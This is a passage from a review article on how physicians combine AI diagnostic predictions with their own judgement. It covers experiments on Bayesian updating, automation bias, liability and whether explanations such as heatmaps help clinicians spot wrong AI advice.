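The physicians in the dipstick group knew that a negative result is more informative than a positive one. They moved their estimates further after negative results, as medical training teaches them to do for a sensitive test, and by about the right amount. In the AI group, positive and negative results shifted estimates by the same amount. Starting from a probability of 50%, the average responses that Huang and colleagues measured would have led to estimates of about 65% after a positive prediction and 35% after a negative one. The correct figures were 67% and 25%.

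Excluding the physicians who ignored the tool did not remove this error. Those who used it reacted slightly too strongly to positive predictions and too weakly to negative ones. They had all the numbers needed for the calculation, but apparently had no familiar rule of thumb for the tool as they did for the dipstick.

The second error concerned overlapping evidence. The physicians assessed three more patients, this time with both an AI prediction and a dipstick result, which always agreed. The researchers told 177 of them that the tool had already used the dipstick result and told the other 195 that it had not. If the tool had made full use of the result, seeing it again would add nothing. In one version, for example, a positive prediction should have raised a probability of 50% to 67%. A positive dipstick result should then have raised it to 74%, but only if the tool had not already used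 that result.

Both groups changed their estimates by almost the same amount. According to Bayes' rule, the average change should have been 7.3 percentage points smaller in the group with overlapping evidence. Every screen showed a reminder of the overlap directly beneath the dipstick result. More than three quarters of the physicians said it was important to see the dipstick separately, although fewer than 30% thought they could interpret it more accurately than the tool.

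This double counting complicates the case for having tools explain their predictions, because the factors listed in an explanation are mostly facts the clinician can already see in the record. If physicians count a dipstick result twice despite an explicit warning, they may well do the same with the blood values in a bar chart.

The errors also affected treatment, though the evidence is thinner. Among physicians who had intended to prescribe antibiotics, a negative dipstick changed the decision in 40% of cases, and a negative AI prediction in only about 25%. Across all negative results, prescribing was about four percentage points higher in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding a redundant positive dipstick to a positive prediction roughly doubled prescribing from 8%. That comparison includes 130 decisions, and the cases without the dipstick always came first, so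 the order may have contributed to the increase.

The work is a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed, and its patients were hypothetical. Physicians who prescribed more in the survey tended to work in clinics that prescribed more to real patients, which suggests that they took the task seriously. But each physician encountered the tool only once and never learned whether it was right. Huang and colleagues cite early evidence from 2026 that radiologists who received feedback over time rejected an AI tool's findings less often, though they still rejected some.

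### Sixty patients with a worthless label

Feedback should also help physicians notice that a tool is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with doctors recruited through the online research platform Prolific. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome, and decided whether to give each one a drug that had not yet been proven to work. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other 30 as less sensitive. Immediately after each decision, the doctor learned whether the patient had recovered.

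The classification gave no information about how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct rating as the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

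| | Patients labelled highly sensitive | Patients labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89% | 56% |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78% | 37% |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The doctors followed the labels and still believed in them at the end. In the first experiment, they therefore withheld a useful drug from almost half of the patients labelled less sensitive. In the second, they also came to believe that a useless drug worked.

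The doctors' own decisions helped to hide the error. In the first experiment, the average doctor treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. Because the drug worked, roughly 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would have recovered. A doctor who only counted recoveries would have concluded that the AI was right, but the difference arose because more patients in the first group had received the drug. Similarly, if hospital staff watch patients with a high risk score more closely, they can find more complications among them even if the score is worthless.

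Sixty patients also provide little evidence. With treated groups of 27 and 17, a 14-percentage-point gap in recovery rates would not be unusual by chance. A doctor who began the first experiment with some confidence in the AI therefore had no strong reason to lose that confidence by the end.

The belief in the useless drug is harder to defend. The average doctor in the second experiment left about 25 patients untreated and would have seen about 18 of them recover, the same proportion as among the patients who took the drug. The doctors may have believed in the drug because they looked mainly at the patients they had treated. About 70% of these recovered, which is close to the effectiveness rating for the "highly sensitive" group in both experiments.

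Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors' deference may have been sensible. Because the disease was invented, the doctors had no knowledge of their own to check the classification against, and nobody told them whether the classification had been validated. Physicians are normally right to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. A doctor seeing a real patient would also have had a history and an examination to consider. The participants' profession was self-reported.

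The design also cannot show that the label had more influence because it came from an AI, since no group received the same classification from another source. In the team's earlier experiments, published in 2025, members of the public made the same mistakes with a classification that was not attributed to an AI. The mistakes may come from how people learn from any label they receive in advance.

The doctors' opinions of AI did not predict their behaviour either. In the first experiment, those who rated the system as more reliable were not significantly more likely to follow its labels. This matters because studies often measure trust by asking people about it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 relied on self-reports.

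### Too little weight and too much

An earlier experiment with radiologists shows how the same person can give a tool too little weight and still be misled by it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, results first released in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest x-rays with or without the predictions of CheXpert, a neural network from 2019, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The network used only the image. Since many chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers judged every answer against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

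By this standard, the network was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to them, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the clinical history did improve their accuracy, so they could use additional information.

The gains and losses from the predictions cancelled out on average. Predictions helped when the network was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident, often correctly, that nothing was wrong. More information would never make a physician do worse on average if the physician followed Bayes' rule and had an accurate view of the tool.

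Agarwal and colleagues compared several models of the radiologists' reasoning. In the one that fitted best, the radiologists gave the network too little weight relative to their own reading, and they treated the two readings as independent although both came from the same image. The researchers show mathematically that underweighting alone could not make the decisions worse. Someone who underweights good advice adjusts in the right direction but not far enough, so any change to their decision is an improvement. If they also treat the readings as independent, the advice can lead them to a worse decision.

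In an invented example, a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of pneumonia at 33%, or odds of 1 to 2. A neural network flags the same shadow, and its flag normally has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the flag reflects only that shadow, it adds no information and the probability should stay at 33%. A radiologist who treats it as an independent second opinion would go up to 60%. One who gives the flag half its normal weight, by taking the square root of the likelihood ratio, would still go up to 46%. That radiologist trusts the network too much for this patient, despite giving it less weight than its general accuracy would justify.

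Other experiments produced much stronger over-reliance. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories for how suspicious a finding is. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of the mammograms when the tool's suggestion was correct and for 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience helped somewhat, but they still got more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which may have led everyone to rely on the tool.

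Wrong suggestions may also change what a radiologist sees. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a different mammography study. When the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer, the typical reader's sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Bayes' rule can't correct for this, because it assumes that the advice doesn't change the physician's own evidence.

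These differences suggest that physicians may discount a tool when they have a firm view and no experience with it, and rely on it when they lack a view or have come to expect it to be right. The Danish physicians knew urinary infections well and had to commit to an estimate before they saw the prediction. Vinas's doctors knew nothing about the disease and saw the label first. The mammography readers had seen the system succeed ten times in a row. No experiment has varied all of these conditions at once, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

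Despite these failures, studies have mostly found that AI helps clinicians. In their review, Strong and colleagues counted 87 studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, and 76 of these reported positive results. But most studies in the review measured short-term performance on particular tasks, and few followed patients. An accurate tool can also raise average performance even if clinicians handle its errors badly, because it makes few of them.

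### The advice that matters most

A tool can improve a physician's decision only by changing it. *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* (Marwaha, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a central dilemma. An algorithm that outperforms physicians must sometimes contradict them, but physicians do not know how to use information that conflicts with their expectations, even if it would lead them to the right answer.

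Disagreements between a physician and a tool are hard to resolve because even the more accurate of the two can often be wrong when they disagree. If a physician is right in 80% of yes-or-no decisions and a tool in 90%, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree in 26% of cases. In 18% of all cases the tool will be right and the physician wrong, and in 8% the reverse. The tool will therefore be right in about 69% of their disagreements.

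A physician who always deferred to the tool would be right more often than before, but would abandon a correct judgement in nearly a third of the disagreements and contribute nothing to the decision. To do better than the tool alone, physicians need some way to tell who is right when they disagree with it. Their own confidence may help, as may information the tool lacks, such as the clinical history in the radiology experiment. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists learn to combine the AI's advice with their own judgement correctly, it would usually be best to give each case to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone.

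Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, 2022) observed radiologists at work in three departments of a large US hospital. One department used an AI tool for breast cancer, one for lung cancer and one for estimating a child's age from the bones. The tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first judgement and came without reasons, which left the radiologists less certain. Only the lung cancer radiologists consistently took the AI's results into account, and they worked to relate those results to what they could see themselves. The radiologists in the other two departments did not do this, and the tools contributed little to their conclusions.

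A radiologist can check a tool's finding by looking at the scan again, but treatment advice is harder to check because nobody can observe what would have happened under a different treatment. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 2023) gave 24 intensive care clinicians an AI tool that recommended treatment for sepsis and asked them to make decisions about real past cases. Some clinicians ignored the advice and some trusted it, but many engaged in what the researchers call negotiation. They might accept one part of a recommendation, reject another and postpone a third until they knew more about how the patient was doing.

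When clinicians negotiate by taking only part of a tool's advice, it is difficult to describe them as simply following or rejecting it. A clinician who gives half the recommended dose and checks again in an hour may be responding well to uncertain advice, or may just be compromising between two opinions, one of which is wrong. One patient's outcome can't show which it was, since patients with sepsis can die even after the best treatment.

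The two studies are older than the current generation of tools, and each was small or confined to one hospital. Better models would more often have good reason to disagree with physicians, so the problem the studies describe is unlikely to disappear as accuracy improves. Marwaha and colleagues propose structured protocols for handling disagreement. A simple option would be for physicians to record their opinion before seeing the tool's. This would preserve an independent judgement, but physicians in the Danish experiment followed that order and still combined the two opinions badly.

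### Liability

Physicians' decisions depend on the consequences of being wrong as well as on what they believe. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues use, a physician acts when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed case. If a miss is four times as harmful as a false alarm, the physician should act at odds above 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. If it is nine times as harmful, the threshold drops to 10%.

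Physicians may weigh their own legal risk as well as the harm to the patient. An AI tool's warning may stay on file, where a lawyer can find it. If this makes a missed diagnosis legally riskier for the physician, they may order another scan even when they don't believe the warning.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician as jurors might. Each participant read one of four stories in which an AI system recommended either standard or non-standard treatment, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the physician more leniently for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care offered no comparable protection.

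This was reassuring for anyone who feared that the law would punish physicians for using AI. It also means that a physician who rejects the AI's advice to provide standard care takes a greater legal risk than one who follows it, even if they have good reasons.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), participants read about a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. If an AI tool had found the bleed, about 73% sided with the patient, compared with 50% if the tool had missed it too. For cancer, the figures were about 79% and 64%. When the tool had also missed the finding, participants were not significantly more lenient towards the radiologist than when there was no tool. They tended to be more lenient when told the tool's error rates.

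For radiologists, the tool therefore adds a legal risk without a matching benefit. Rejecting an alarm can count against them later, but the tool's agreement does little to excuse their errors. Their safest response is to follow up every alarm, even those they believe to be false. In a hospital where most alarms are false, this would mean many unnecessary scans and biopsies.

Accountability may also make physicians more careful. In an article by the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggests that automation bias may decrease when users feel responsible for their decisions. But feeling responsible for making a good decision is different from fearing a recorded disagreement with the tool, and the jury experiments suggest that the law may encourage that fear. Both experiments used short written stories, and participants answered without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating with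 other jurors. They also knew that the patient had been harmed, which makes any decision look worse.

How much liability matters to physicians will vary from country to country. None of the Danish physicians in the dipstick experiment mentioned liability when Huang and colleagues asked what had influenced their use of the AI tool. In Denmark, patients can receive compensation for a medical injury without anyone assigning blame to an individual, and malpractice suits are very rare. The Danish physicians who ignored the tool had other reasons, and American physicians might share those reasons and also worry about being sued.

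## Do explanations help clinicians tell right advice from wrong?

When a physician and a tool disagree, an explanation might show which of them is wrong. For example, the physician can dismiss a pneumonia warning if the explanation shows it was based on the shadow of a rib, but look again if it was based on a patch of lung they had overlooked. Researchers have tested explanations on clinicians in dozens of studies, but many did not measure whether the clinicians could spot wrong answers.

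### Trust, accuracy and caught errors

Trust is the easiest outcome to measure, because researchers only have to ask. Yesmin, Shirmin and Bristy (2026), in *Bridging the Trust Gap*, showed 14 health professionals in Bangladesh three ways of presenting a maternal health risk score. The participants preferred the most detailed explanation in 30 of 42 choices, and in 55% of their answers they said they would trust the explanations in practice. They made no decisions about patients, so the survey cannot show whether the trust was deserved.

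Other researchers measure accuracy, the share of all patients for whom clinicians reach the right answer. But an explanation can raise both trust and accuracy while making clinicians worse at catching the tool's errors.

An invented example shows how. A tool answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 80% of patients and a clinician does so for 70%, and their errors are unrelated. Without explanations, the clinician accepts the tool's answer 60% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, and otherwise relies on their own judgement. With explanations, the clinician accepts it 75% of the time, again whether it is right or wrong. The formula for overall accuracy is:

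accuracy = acceptance × 0.80 + (1 − acceptance) × 0.70

| Clinician's accuracy | Accepts 60% of advice | Accepts 75% of advice |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 76% | 77.5% |
| Patients for whom the tool is right | 88% | 92.5% |
| Patients for whom the tool is wrong | 28% | 17.5% |

Among 1,000 patients, the clinician's errors fall from 240 to 225, but among the 200 for whom the tool is wrong, they rise from 144 to 165. If a study reported only trust and overall accuracy, readers would conclude that the explanations had helped.

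The overall gain also depends on the tool being more accurate than the clinician. If the tool were right for only 60% of patients at a new hospital, the same rise in acceptance would lower the clinician's accuracy from 64% to 62.5%. To do better than the tool, the clinician has to accept right advice more often than wrong advice. If the tool were right for 80% of patients, and explanations raised acceptance of right advice to 75% but lowered acceptance of wrong advice to 45%, the clinician's accuracy would be 81.7%, slightly above the tool's.

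Experiments on explanations can mislead in two ways. If they include only right advice, anything that makes clinicians follow advice more often will look helpful. If they compare an explained tool with no tool at all, the benefit of the advice will be mistaken for a benefit of the explanation. In *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) recommend comparing people's performance with and without explanations while keeping the tool's predictions the same, and recording whether they detect errors, but few experiments do both.

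### Explanations of treatment advice

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, did both. They gave 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, 17 short descriptions of patients with depression and asked them to choose an antidepressant for each. Five descriptions came without advice, eight with a good recommendation and four with a bad one. The researchers made up the recommendations and labelled each one as the output of a different model, so that participants would not form a view of how reliable the tool was.

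Five experts had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as 0 (worst), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best), and a clinician's score was the rating of the drug they chose. One version of the recommendations had no explanation. A second had a placebo explanation, a sentence saying only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. A third listed four features of the patient's history, and a fourth gave prescribing rules of thumb, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia.

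| Explanation | Average score with a good recommendation | Average score with a bad recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored 0.357 without any recommendation and averaged 0.356 when they saw the simulated tool's advice, although the tool alone would have scored 0.667. Bad recommendations lowered their scores, and no type of explanation clearly protected them. They scored lowest when a bad recommendation came with a list of features, the only combination that was significantly worse than no advice. However, their scores with this combination were not significantly worse than with a bad recommendation and no explanation, so the experiment does not establish that the list made bad advice more persuasive.

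Clinicians who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not at all familiar with it. But clinicians who were more familiar with it tended to rate the recommendations as more useful, so the ratings were a misleading guide to who was using the tool.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, found the same gap between opinions and behaviour. They asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluids and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for 16 patients each. Depending on the patient, a doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI tool's suggested doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the features that mattered most.

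Sepsis has no agreed correct dose, so the researchers measured how far the advice moved prescriptions away from those of doctors who saw no advice. Fluid doses moved by an average of 90 ml per hour with the AI's suggestion alone and 85 ml per hour when it came with an explanation. Vasopressor doses moved by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in both cases. The advice influenced the doctors, but explaining it did not increase that influence. Without a correct dose, the researchers could not determine whether that was good.

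The doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5, and those who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained suggestions more closely. Several commented that the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. A doctor cannot tell from a list of features whether this is a reason to distrust the tool or whether the model is using a real pattern that doctors don't usually notice.

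*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) describes a later simulation that included unsafe advice. Physicians examined a mannequin, looked through the patient's data and gave a prescription to a researcher who played the nurse. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe. They had little reason to, unless they already suspected a problem. Physicians did respond to the advice itself. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), another paper on simulated sepsis patients, they changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the AI's suggestion.

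### Explanations of images

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues directly tested whether explanations help clinicians recognize a faulty model in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They recruited 457 US hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read descriptions and viewed chest x-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The researchers randomly assigned them to see a model's predictions either alone or with saliency heatmaps of the x-ray.

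The predictions came from a standard model for some patients and from a deliberately biased one for others. One biased model diagnosed pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The participants' accuracy without predictions was 73.0%.

| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

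The heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased model by about two percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Even at the upper end of the margin of error, a reduction of about seven points, the clinicians would have done worse than with no tool. Two thirds of the participants had not known that AI models could be biased in this way, so they may not have realised that the heatmaps could help them check for it.

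In other studies, clinicians saw only correct advice. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) showed 222 physicians eight chest x-rays, each with a correct diagnosis. Some also had a mark where the condition was visible. The analysis used the six x-rays that were suitable. The marks improved the performance of internal and emergency medicine doctors by 5.7%. Radiologists improved by 3.4%, which was not statistically significant.

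This is useful evidence that a mark can help a less specialised doctor find something that is there. It doesn't show how doctors respond to wrong advice, and a mark in the wrong place might have been just as persuasive. The marks also showed where the disease was, not how a model had reached its answer. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) lists the lack of wrong advice among its limitations.

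In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), 116 dermatologists distinguished melanomas from harmless moles, first alone, then with an AI tool's diagnoses, and finally with both diagnoses and explanations. The explanations named features that dermatologists use and showed where they were in the image. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from about 66% to 72% with the diagnoses alone and to 73% with the explanations. The increase from adding explanations was not statistically significant, but trust in the tool and confidence in the diagnosis both rose significantly. Dermatologists trusted the tool more when its reasons overlapped more with their own, but a dermatologist and a tool with the same reasons may also make the same error.

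*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), a later study of a similar tool, did find a gain. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, and their balanced accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with explanations than with the tool alone. Eye tracking suggested that they had to think harder when they disagreed with the tool. The comparison isolates the effect of the explanations, but balanced accuracy combines cases in which the tool was right with cases in which it was wrong. The gain could therefore have come from dermatologists accepting the tool's advice more often, as in the invented example.

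The average effect of explanations can also hide differences between clinicians. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested a model that estimates the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image and explains its estimate by comparing parts of the image with typical examples. The model's predictions reduced the clinicians' average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further improvement was not significant, and some clinicians did worse with the explanations than without them.

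### Experiments reported in 2026

More recent work has not settled the question. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 participants, whom they describe as physicians although 15% were medical students. The participants compared eight formats for explaining a chest x-ray diagnosis, and saw one right diagnosis and one wrong one in each format. Most (88%) thought it important for AI to explain its diagnoses, and half of the participants trusted the wrong diagnoses.

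Heatmaps led to the most false answers. The participants also found a diagnosis with a heatmap harder to understand than one with no explanation. They most liked a box around the suspicious area together with a written report, but 32% of the answers with this format were still false and another 20% were partly false. Half of the tool's diagnoses in the survey were wrong, so these rates do not apply to a tool that is usually right. The rates also do not show that the explanations caused the misplaced trust, since clinicians in other experiments also followed wrong advice that came without explanations.

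A larger trial on brain scans gives more support to explanations. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced participants looked for bleeding in 50 head scans, once without AI, once with the AI's predictions, and once with the predictions plus marks on the scan. The AI was right for 80% of the scans.

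When the tool was right and marked the scan, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times those without AI. At that ratio, a clinician who would be right 80% of the time alone would be right about 88% of the time. But the figure covers only correct advice, and it combines the effect of the marks with that of the prediction because the comparison is with no AI.

An earlier abstract by Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, appears to describe the same trial. They report that the marks made clinicians less likely to reject right advice, especially when a bleed was hard to see. Neither account reports that the marks helped clinicians reject wrong advice.

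The trial's other main finding was that rejecting right advice did more harm than accepting wrong advice. This result depends partly on the tool's accuracy. The tool made 40 right predictions and 10 wrong ones, so clinicians had four times as many chances to reject right advice as to accept wrong advice. A less accurate tool could reverse the result. But if a hospital knows its tool is good and accepts that clinicians may catch fewer of its errors, the finding is a serious argument for explanations that simply make clinicians more willing to agree.

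However, HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that in a study of skin disease, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, clinicians did best when they saw only the model's prediction and its confidence, without similar images, heatmaps or a written rationale. People without medical training became more accurate with every type of explanation, mainly because they deferred to the AI. Participants also relied on the AI more when they saw an explanation before forming their own view.

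### What reviews can count

Din and colleagues reviewed 51 medical imaging studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. They grouped the studies that measured an outcome directly according to the direction of the result.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
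| Safety, including over-reliance | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Counting studies gives one with six clinicians as much weight as one with 97 and ignores the size of each effect, so the first two rows may look more encouraging than they should. The median study had ten participants. Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias, partly because they were so small. Researchers may also be less likely to publish disappointing results.

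Another problem is that the row on decisions mixes studies that compared explained AI with plain AI and studies that compared it with no AI. One of the positive examples in the review is *Evaluating the clinical utility of artificial intelligence assistance and its explanation* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024), in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with predictions and heatmaps. Most of the improvement came from the predictions, and adding heatmaps made no significant difference. When neurosurgeons changed their decisions because of a heatmap, 31% of the changes were wrong.

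The safety row is the most relevant to catching errors, but it contains only six studies. Both positive results came from Cabitza and colleagues, who had designed their explanations to make clinicians think harder. In one experiment, ten clinicians saw arguments for and against a diagnosis. In the other, 16 readers saw similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%.

*The impact of AI explanations on clinicians' trust and diagnostic accuracy in breast cancer* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2025) reports one of the negative results. In the experiment, 28 clinicians received increasingly detailed explanations, from a confidence score to a map of the tumour's location. They did worse with the more detailed versions than with the simplest one. Their trust did not change significantly, so they apparently did not notice that the extra detail hindered them.

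Din and colleagues see the most promise in explanations that use examples, such as similar cases or counterfactual images. The experiment they consider most rigorous randomly assigned 118 people to three types of explanation and found that counterfactual images did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, so the results are poor evidence of whether these explanations would help a radiologist catch an error.

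Only four of the 51 studies took place during real patient care or in conditions close to it, and their results differ. Din and colleagues report that emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses when they saw AI predictions of Covid-19 with heatmaps on chest x-rays. Clinicians at three centres improved at grading narrowed neck arteries when they used an AI tool that gave explanations. None of the 51 studies followed clinicians long enough to show whether they learned when to trust the explanations.

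Even the effect on trust is less consistent outside this set of studies. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI Applications in Health Care* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten studies. Explanations increased trust in five of them and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, trust could go up or down depending on how clear and coherent the explanation was. More trust is an improvement only if clinicians trusted the tool too little before, and a trust score doesn't measure whether they did.

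### Why explanations fail to expose errors

One cause is that the explanation itself may be wrong. Most of these experiments used post hoc methods, which approximate the model. The Australian intensive care staff saw two such methods that gave different vital signs as important for the same alert. Din and colleagues also describe a study in which ten radiologists rated heatmaps of the prostate poorly because the maps often marked the wrong place. How sensible an explanation looks is therefore an unreliable guide to whether the prediction is right, and a clinician who dismisses every prediction with an odd explanation will reject some good advice.

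Even a faithful heatmap shows only which part of the image the network relied on, not which features there led to the diagnosis. A heatmap that highlights the lower left lung for a diagnosis of pneumonia may look the same whether the diagnosis is right or wrong.

A radiologist who sees colour over the lung then supplies the missing reason by looking for signs of pneumonia there, and faint signs of something are easy to find on a chest x-ray. The radiologist may mistake what is largely their own reasoning for the model's. A review by Din and colleagues cites an experiment with six clinicians in which explanations based on image features and typical examples increased confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones. Clinicians may also overestimate how well they have understood an explanation, as 27 ophthalmologists did in another study in the review.

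Checking also takes time. In the brain-scan trial, clinicians with correct, marked predictions were on average less than two seconds faster than clinicians without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors in Nagendran's study took about 80 seconds per patient with or without explanations. The explanations may have been quick to read, or the doctors may have barely read them. On a busy ward, a clinician who spent an extra 20 seconds on each of 60 alerts would lose 20 minutes of a shift.

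*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), by the computer scientists Fok and Weld, argues that an explanation helps people outperform an AI tool only if it lets them verify the tool's answer. A drawn route through a maze is easy to check, but a diagnosis rarely is, because a list of important features does not prove that the diagnosis follows from them. A mark on a brain scan is easier to check, because the radiologist can look at the marked spot and see whether there is blood. But if the tool misses a bleed, there is no mark to check, and the radiologist still has to search the whole scan.

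The likelihood ratios from the dipstick example can be used to work out how much a useful explanation could achieve. In the invented example with an 80% accurate tool and a 70% accurate clinician, suppose that the explanation looks odd for 30% of the tool's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Suppose also that this does not depend on whether the clinician is right. The clinician and the tool disagree about 38% of patients:

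| Share of all patients | Explanation looks normal | Explanation looks odd |
|---|---|---|
| They disagree and the tool is right | 21.6% | 2.4% |
| They disagree and the clinician is right | 9.8% | 4.2% |

When the clinician and the tool disagree, the clinician should side with the tool if the explanation looks normal, since the tool will be right in 69% of those cases. If the explanation looks odd, the clinician should keep their own answer, since the tool will be right in only 36%. A clinician who followed this rule perfectly would be right for 81.8% of patients, compared with 80% for one who always accepted the tool's answer.

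In this example, an odd explanation is three times as common with wrong answers as with right ones, yet it adds less than two percentage points. An experiment would need about 7,500 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues collected 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists who read mammograms, and found that heatmaps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions. Most experiments are far smaller, so their null results are evidence against large benefits but cannot rule out small ones.

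### A false hope?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam anticipated much of this in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They argued that existing methods can roughly describe how a model behaves in general but cannot justify its output for an individual patient. Their main reason was the "interpretability gap", their term for the step where a person must decide what an explanation means. People tend to assume the model looked at whatever they would have considered important, so a heatmap in a plausible place reassures them too easily.

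They added that a clinician who is given an explanation has to judge whether it reflects the model, as well as whether the prediction is right. Usually nobody can say how often explanations do reflect the model. Ghassemi and her co-authors concluded that clinicians and regulators should not require explanations of individual decisions as a safeguard. They wanted models to be tested thoroughly instead, on data from their own hospital and from others, and saw explanations mainly as an aid for developers and auditors.

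Ghassemi later helped run the x-ray experiment in which marks improved non-radiologists' performance. That result is compatible with her argument, which was about the ability to judge whether a prediction is right, because every diagnosis in the experiment was correct.

In their 2025 reply to such criticism, Cinà and colleagues accept that current methods have real faults but object to relying on testing alone. They see explanations as the main defence against losing control of AI tools, and argue that clinical validation cannot guarantee that control by itself. Their worry is reasonable, because a trial measures average performance on the patients and equipment it included, whereas a doctor has to decide about one patient, perhaps after the hospital has bought a new scanner. If the model fails in a way the trial did not cover, the doctor will get no warning from its excellent trial results.

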